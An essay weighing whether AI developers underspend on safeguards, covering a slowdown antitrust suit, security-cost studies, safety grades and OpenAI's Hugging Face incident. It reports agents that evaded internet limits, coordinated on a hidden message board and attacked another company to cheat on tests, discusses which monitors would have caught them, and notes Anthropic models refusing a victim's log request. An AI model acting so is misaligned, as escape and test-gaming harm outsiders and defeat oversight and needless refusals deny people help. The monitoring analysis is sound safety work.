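On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". He wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

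Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. The leaders of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also voiced support.

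Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions. They are suing under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and draw on the companies' own public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

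The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The court will have to decide whether public support for the same idea amounts to an agreement.

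In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can show restraint without a contract because each watches the other's progress and responds to it. Companies could therefore achieve some restraint by publishing evaluations and making separate commitments, which carries less legal risk than private talks about pace. But where either racing or restraint could last, each firm needs some reason to expect restraint from the other, and talks are the most direct way to provide one.

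Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose a waiver altogether. They call the request "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. In Tsoy's results, competing deployers would earn more if they all spent less on safety, so a waiver should let companies agree on minimum safeguards but not on maximum ones, and should not cover prices.

The government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord may lead companies to expect more care from each other, but a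 company that finds the audits too expensive can stop paying for them.

In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A legal minimum would bind every company without requiring rivals to agree, and companies could pass most of the cost it adds to each sale on to customers.

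## Do developers in fact spend too little?

A developer spends too little on safeguards if one more dollar would have prevented more than a dollar of harm. Economic models predict underspending when much of the harm falls on outsiders, but most public evidence on spending doesn't show how much harm another dollar would prevent.

### The test for underinvestment

A developer that spends a small share of its compute on safeguards isn't necessarily spending too little. Suppose one company sorts holiday photos and spends 1% of its compute on safeguards, while another runs agents that move money between bank accounts and spends 20%. If spending another $100,000 on safeguards would prevent $30,000 of harm at the photo company and $250,000 at the payments company, only the payments company is spending too little.

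To show that a company spent too little, a critic has to name a safeguard it could have bought, add up the full cost, including refusals and delay, and estimate the harm it would have prevented, both to the company and to outsiders. If the safeguard would have saved the company more than it cost, the company made a mistake, and better information might correct it. But if it was worth buying only because of outsiders' losses, the company may have understood the risk and still had no financial reason to buy it.

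The critic also has to judge the company by what it could have known at the time. Suppose a $100,000 safeguard would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million. The expected loss is only $10,000, so a company is right not to buy the safeguard. If a thousand companies make that choice, about one will lose $10 million and look careless.

Pledges and spending shares are the weakest evidence on whether developers spend too little, because they describe only what a company puts into safeguards. Surveys of missing controls and tests of model behavior are stronger evidence. The best evidence is a company's own list, made after an incident, of safeguards it had but wasn't using.

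### Security effort that costs more than it saves

Researchers have studied cybersecurity for much longer than AI safeguards, and some think part of the effort spent on security is wasted. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft counted the time users spend following security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

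The same calculation applies to AI products. If each user sends ten messages a day, a filter that adds half a second to each message takes five seconds a day from every user, and that time doesn't appear on any bill.

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) compares money instead of time. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Without filters, the spammers would have sent and earned far more, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the spending was wasteful. Because both figures are totals, they also don't show whether slightly more or slightly less filtering would be worth buying.

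Soo Hoo's finding that companies' last security dollar brought a low return is closer to the test, but it leaves out benefits to outsiders. So in ordinary corporate security, there is little sign that companies spend less than their own interests justify, and hardly anyone has measured what others would gain if companies spent more.

### Deployers and access controls

The most quoted figure about deployers comes from IBM, which found in 2025 that 97% of organisations reporting AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* cites it as a sign that companies' controls lag behind their AI. But the figure covers only organisations that reported an incident, and judging whether the controls would have helped requires knowing how many of the others lacked them too.

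The invented figures in the table below show how much this matters. Of 1,000 hypothetical organisations, 100 had an incident, and 97 of those lacked controls.

| Share of incident-free organisations lacking controls | Incident rate without controls | Incident rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 17.7% | 0.7% |

Access controls make no difference in the top row, while in the bottom row organisations without them have incidents about 27 times as often. IBM's 97% figure is equally consistent with both.

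Even a large gap between the two rates would need careful interpretation. Organisations with good access controls probably also have better staff and simpler systems, which would make the controls look more effective than they are. But these organisations also tend to keep better logs and so notice more of their incidents, which would have the opposite effect.

A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to testing whether developers spend too little. It found that 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than necessary, 79% say agents create access routes that are hard to monitor, and only 22% apply their access-control frameworks consistently.

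Removing privileges that an agent doesn't need won't make it less useful, so the only cost is staff time. Suppose a company spends $20,000 finding and removing them, and a data breach would cost it $5 million. The work pays for itself within a year if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 0.4 percentage points. A company whose agents can read customer records could plausibly achieve that.

The survey has weaknesses. People who answer a security body's questions probably work in security, and they may call a privilege unnecessary when the product team has a use for it. Some may also hope the results will help them get a bigger budget. And the 74% figure counts organisations without weighting them by danger, so a company whose agent can see a calendar it never uses counts as much as one whose agent can empty a bank account.

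These companies may also be limited by their existing systems rather than by money. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* distinguishes yearly spending on defence, which a firm can raise quickly, from the access controls and data architecture it inherits, which change slowly. A firm that adopted agents faster than it could redesign its systems might prevent more harm by connecting fewer agents this year than by hiring another security team.

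### A pledge of 20%

The best-known case of a provider's safety budget falling short is that of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged the team 20% of its compute over four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members left. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

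One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never set a clear method for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. The table applies these readings to an imaginary company that has 100 units of compute a year when it makes the pledge and doubles its compute every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
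|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so even on the most generous reading, the promised amount soon becomes a small share of what a growing company uses. On the last reading, a team with almost no compute after ten months would still have been on schedule. A useful pledge would therefore state the amount for each year and whether it grows with the company.

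The episode is good evidence that OpenAI didn't do what most people thought it had promised, but weaker evidence that it spent too little. Kahn's source said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so more compute would have allowed more research, but nobody can say how much harm that research would have prevented. The research was also long-term, so we can't infer much from the shortage about whether OpenAI spent enough on safeguards for the products it was selling.

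OpenAI described a newer pledge with a similar problem in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, but it is unclear how much of the money will go to safety. OpenAI also reported that a $2 million fund for outside research on AI and mental health drew more than 1,000 applications, which works out at less than $2,000 each. Researchers clearly proposed more work than the fund could pay for, though the number of applications doesn't show how many were good.

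### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest independent ratings of AI companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
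|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may well have the weakest safeguards, but the graders also had less information about them, and answering the survey was itself one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report. It left out investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The grades therefore can't be used to estimate how much companies spend on safeguards.

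Z.ai got a D- even though it reported having every emergency measure on the survey's list, including a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours. It got the low grade partly because it has published no safety framework. If its answers are true, Z.ai has some useful protections that its grade hardly reflects.

Skipping a safeguard can also be a sensible saving. One safeguard the survey covered was training a company's newest model to excel at dangerous tasks, to see how much harm it could do if misused. OpenAI had not done this for GPT-5.5. It explained that outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have, so it instead tested versions that don't refuse requests. It did run the costlier test on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download.

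The index is more useful for its specific advice. It recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely within the company. The experts based this advice on evidence from before the break-in at Hugging Face, which began with a model that OpenAI was using only internally.

### What tests of behaviour could add

A developer's spending matters less than how its models behave. Suppose an independent tester gives the same tasks to models from several developers, and one model cheats in 1% of runs while another cheats in 60%.

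That gap would show that a much lower rate is technically possible. It wouldn't prove that the second developer was wrong to stop where it did, because the test doesn't measure what it takes to reach a lower rate or how much harm the cheating does.

The same results would come much closer to showing how much a deployer choosing between the two models should spend. If finding and undoing each case of cheating costs $10, cheating would cost $6.00 per task with the worse model and $0.10 with the better one, so the deployer should switch if the better model costs less than $5.90 more per task. But cheating may be much rarer in the deployer's own work than in the tester's scenarios. If both rates were a hundredth as high, the better model would be worth only about six cents more per task, so the deployer should measure the rates on its own tasks before choosing.

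### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not use

The best-documented case for judging a provider's spending is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had reduced their refusals to do so. According to its account, the company already had several protections that it did not apply to these tests.

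| Protection | Where OpenAI already used it | What it might have done | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning | Many training runs and most internal coding agents | Paged staff more than a day before the break-in | Compute |
| Automatic review of agents' actions | Customer products | Flagged many of the dangerous actions | Compute |
| ChatGPT's standard instructions and software | Customer products | Cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of over 100 | A less informative test |
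| Passing on a warning | Nowhere consistently | Triggered an investigation up to six weeks earlier | Staff time |

The claim about the monitors deserves less weight because it refers to the system that OpenAI was running in August, after investigators had made it better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The version available in early July might have missed some of that behaviour. ChatGPT's instructions are also a doubtful case, because the test was meant to find out what the models could do without such restraints.

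Automatic review is a stronger example. OpenAI already had the system, and reviewing a model's actions needn't change the test's result unless the reviewer stops them. Turning off refusals also makes every other protection more valuable, because dangerous actions that the model would have refused now reach it.

The cheapest protection OpenAI missed was responding sooner to early warning signs, which would have cost almost nothing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of those events. They removed exposed credentials, had the affected system rebuilt, and let the tests resume. Less than a week later, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

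Giving agents an acceptable way to stop would also have been inexpensive. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Deleting them would have defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to show when models became able to solve harder problems. Rewarding agents for reporting that they were stuck would have allowed the tasks to stay in the test.

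### Would the monitoring have been worth its cost?

OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours on its investigation. At 20% overhead, the same compute would have been enough to monitor 15 million GPU hours of testing. But this comparison relies on hindsight, because nobody knew before July that an incident would happen.

Suppose that OpenAI could reasonably have put the chance of such an incident at 5%, and that a monitor would have halved that chance. Counting only the investigation, the monitor was worth 3 million × 5% × 50%, or 75,000 GPU hours, which is enough to monitor 375,000 GPU hours of tests. If the tests used less than that, OpenAI should have monitored them in its own interest. If outsiders stood to lose as much as OpenAI, monitoring would have been worthwhile for society up to 750,000 GPU hours of tests.

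These limits leave out the training pause, lawsuits and lost trust, so the true limits were probably several times higher. They would be lower if the chance of an incident was below 5%. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like this, though it agrees that the details would have been hard to predict. Evidence that a model could attack another company also didn't establish that it would choose to do so to cheat on a test.

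By late May, an agent had already got past its limits on internet access, so a serious incident was more likely than it had seemed in April. The case for monitoring is therefore much stronger for the tests OpenAI restarted in July than for everything it had run before.

OpenAI did a fair amount of monitoring but concentrated it on training runs and on models in internal use. It says it considered these the riskiest work because they combined advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. The hacking tests had a similar combination but no such monitoring. The problem seems to have been how OpenAI divided its monitoring budget more than how large the budget was. Moving some monitoring from low-risk coding work to these tests might have prevented the break-in without raising total spending.

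### Evidence of spending enough, or too much

Since the break-in, OpenAI has accepted a large monitoring overhead, paused training twice and shelved a finished model. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue probably would not have done all of this. The increase in spending also doesn't prove that the old budget was wrong. A company that learns its models could do more damage than it thought should spend more, even if its earlier budget was right given what it knew at the time.

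However, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies give up little until they have to keep such a pledge, so these changes may be better evidence of future spending than of this year's budgets.

Companies can also spend too much on a particular safeguard. When Hugging Face needed help with the logs of the attack, two Anthropic models refused, which delayed a victim trying to defend itself. Anthropic's later update to Fable's biology safeguards showed that many of the switches to a weaker model were avoidable, although preventing them would have taken engineering time before the launch.

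A company can easily spend too much on some safeguards and too little on others. Customers complain about a filter that is too strict, and reporters can test it themselves. But nobody outside the company sees that an internal test is running without a monitor until something goes wrong. A provider that responds to complaints will therefore tend to correct its visible mistakes sooner, whether they involve too much safeguarding or too little.

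### How far the evidence goes

The evidence doesn't show that companies generally spend too little on ordinary cybersecurity by their own standards, and there is some evidence of waste. Many companies that deploy AI admit to giving agents access they don't need, and removing it is probably worthwhile where the agents handle money or private data. We can't tell from the surveys how many companies have agents like that with unneeded access.

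In one well-documented case, a provider left existing protections switched off where they were likely to be worth their cost. The other evidence on providers shows broken promises and weak disclosure. None of it measures how much outsiders would gain from the next dollar spent on safeguards, so the general claim that providers spend too little still rests mainly on theory.

OpenAI could now supply better evidence, because since August its monitors have covered work that previously went unmonitored. The serious problems they find in that work would show how much the lack of monitoring was costing. Suppose they find one problem a year that would have had a 10% chance of becoming a $70 million incident. Catching it is worth $7 million, enough to justify a 20% overhead on up to $35 million of compute a year. If OpenAI published the number of such problems and the amount of compute newly covered,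 outsiders could do this calculation themselves.
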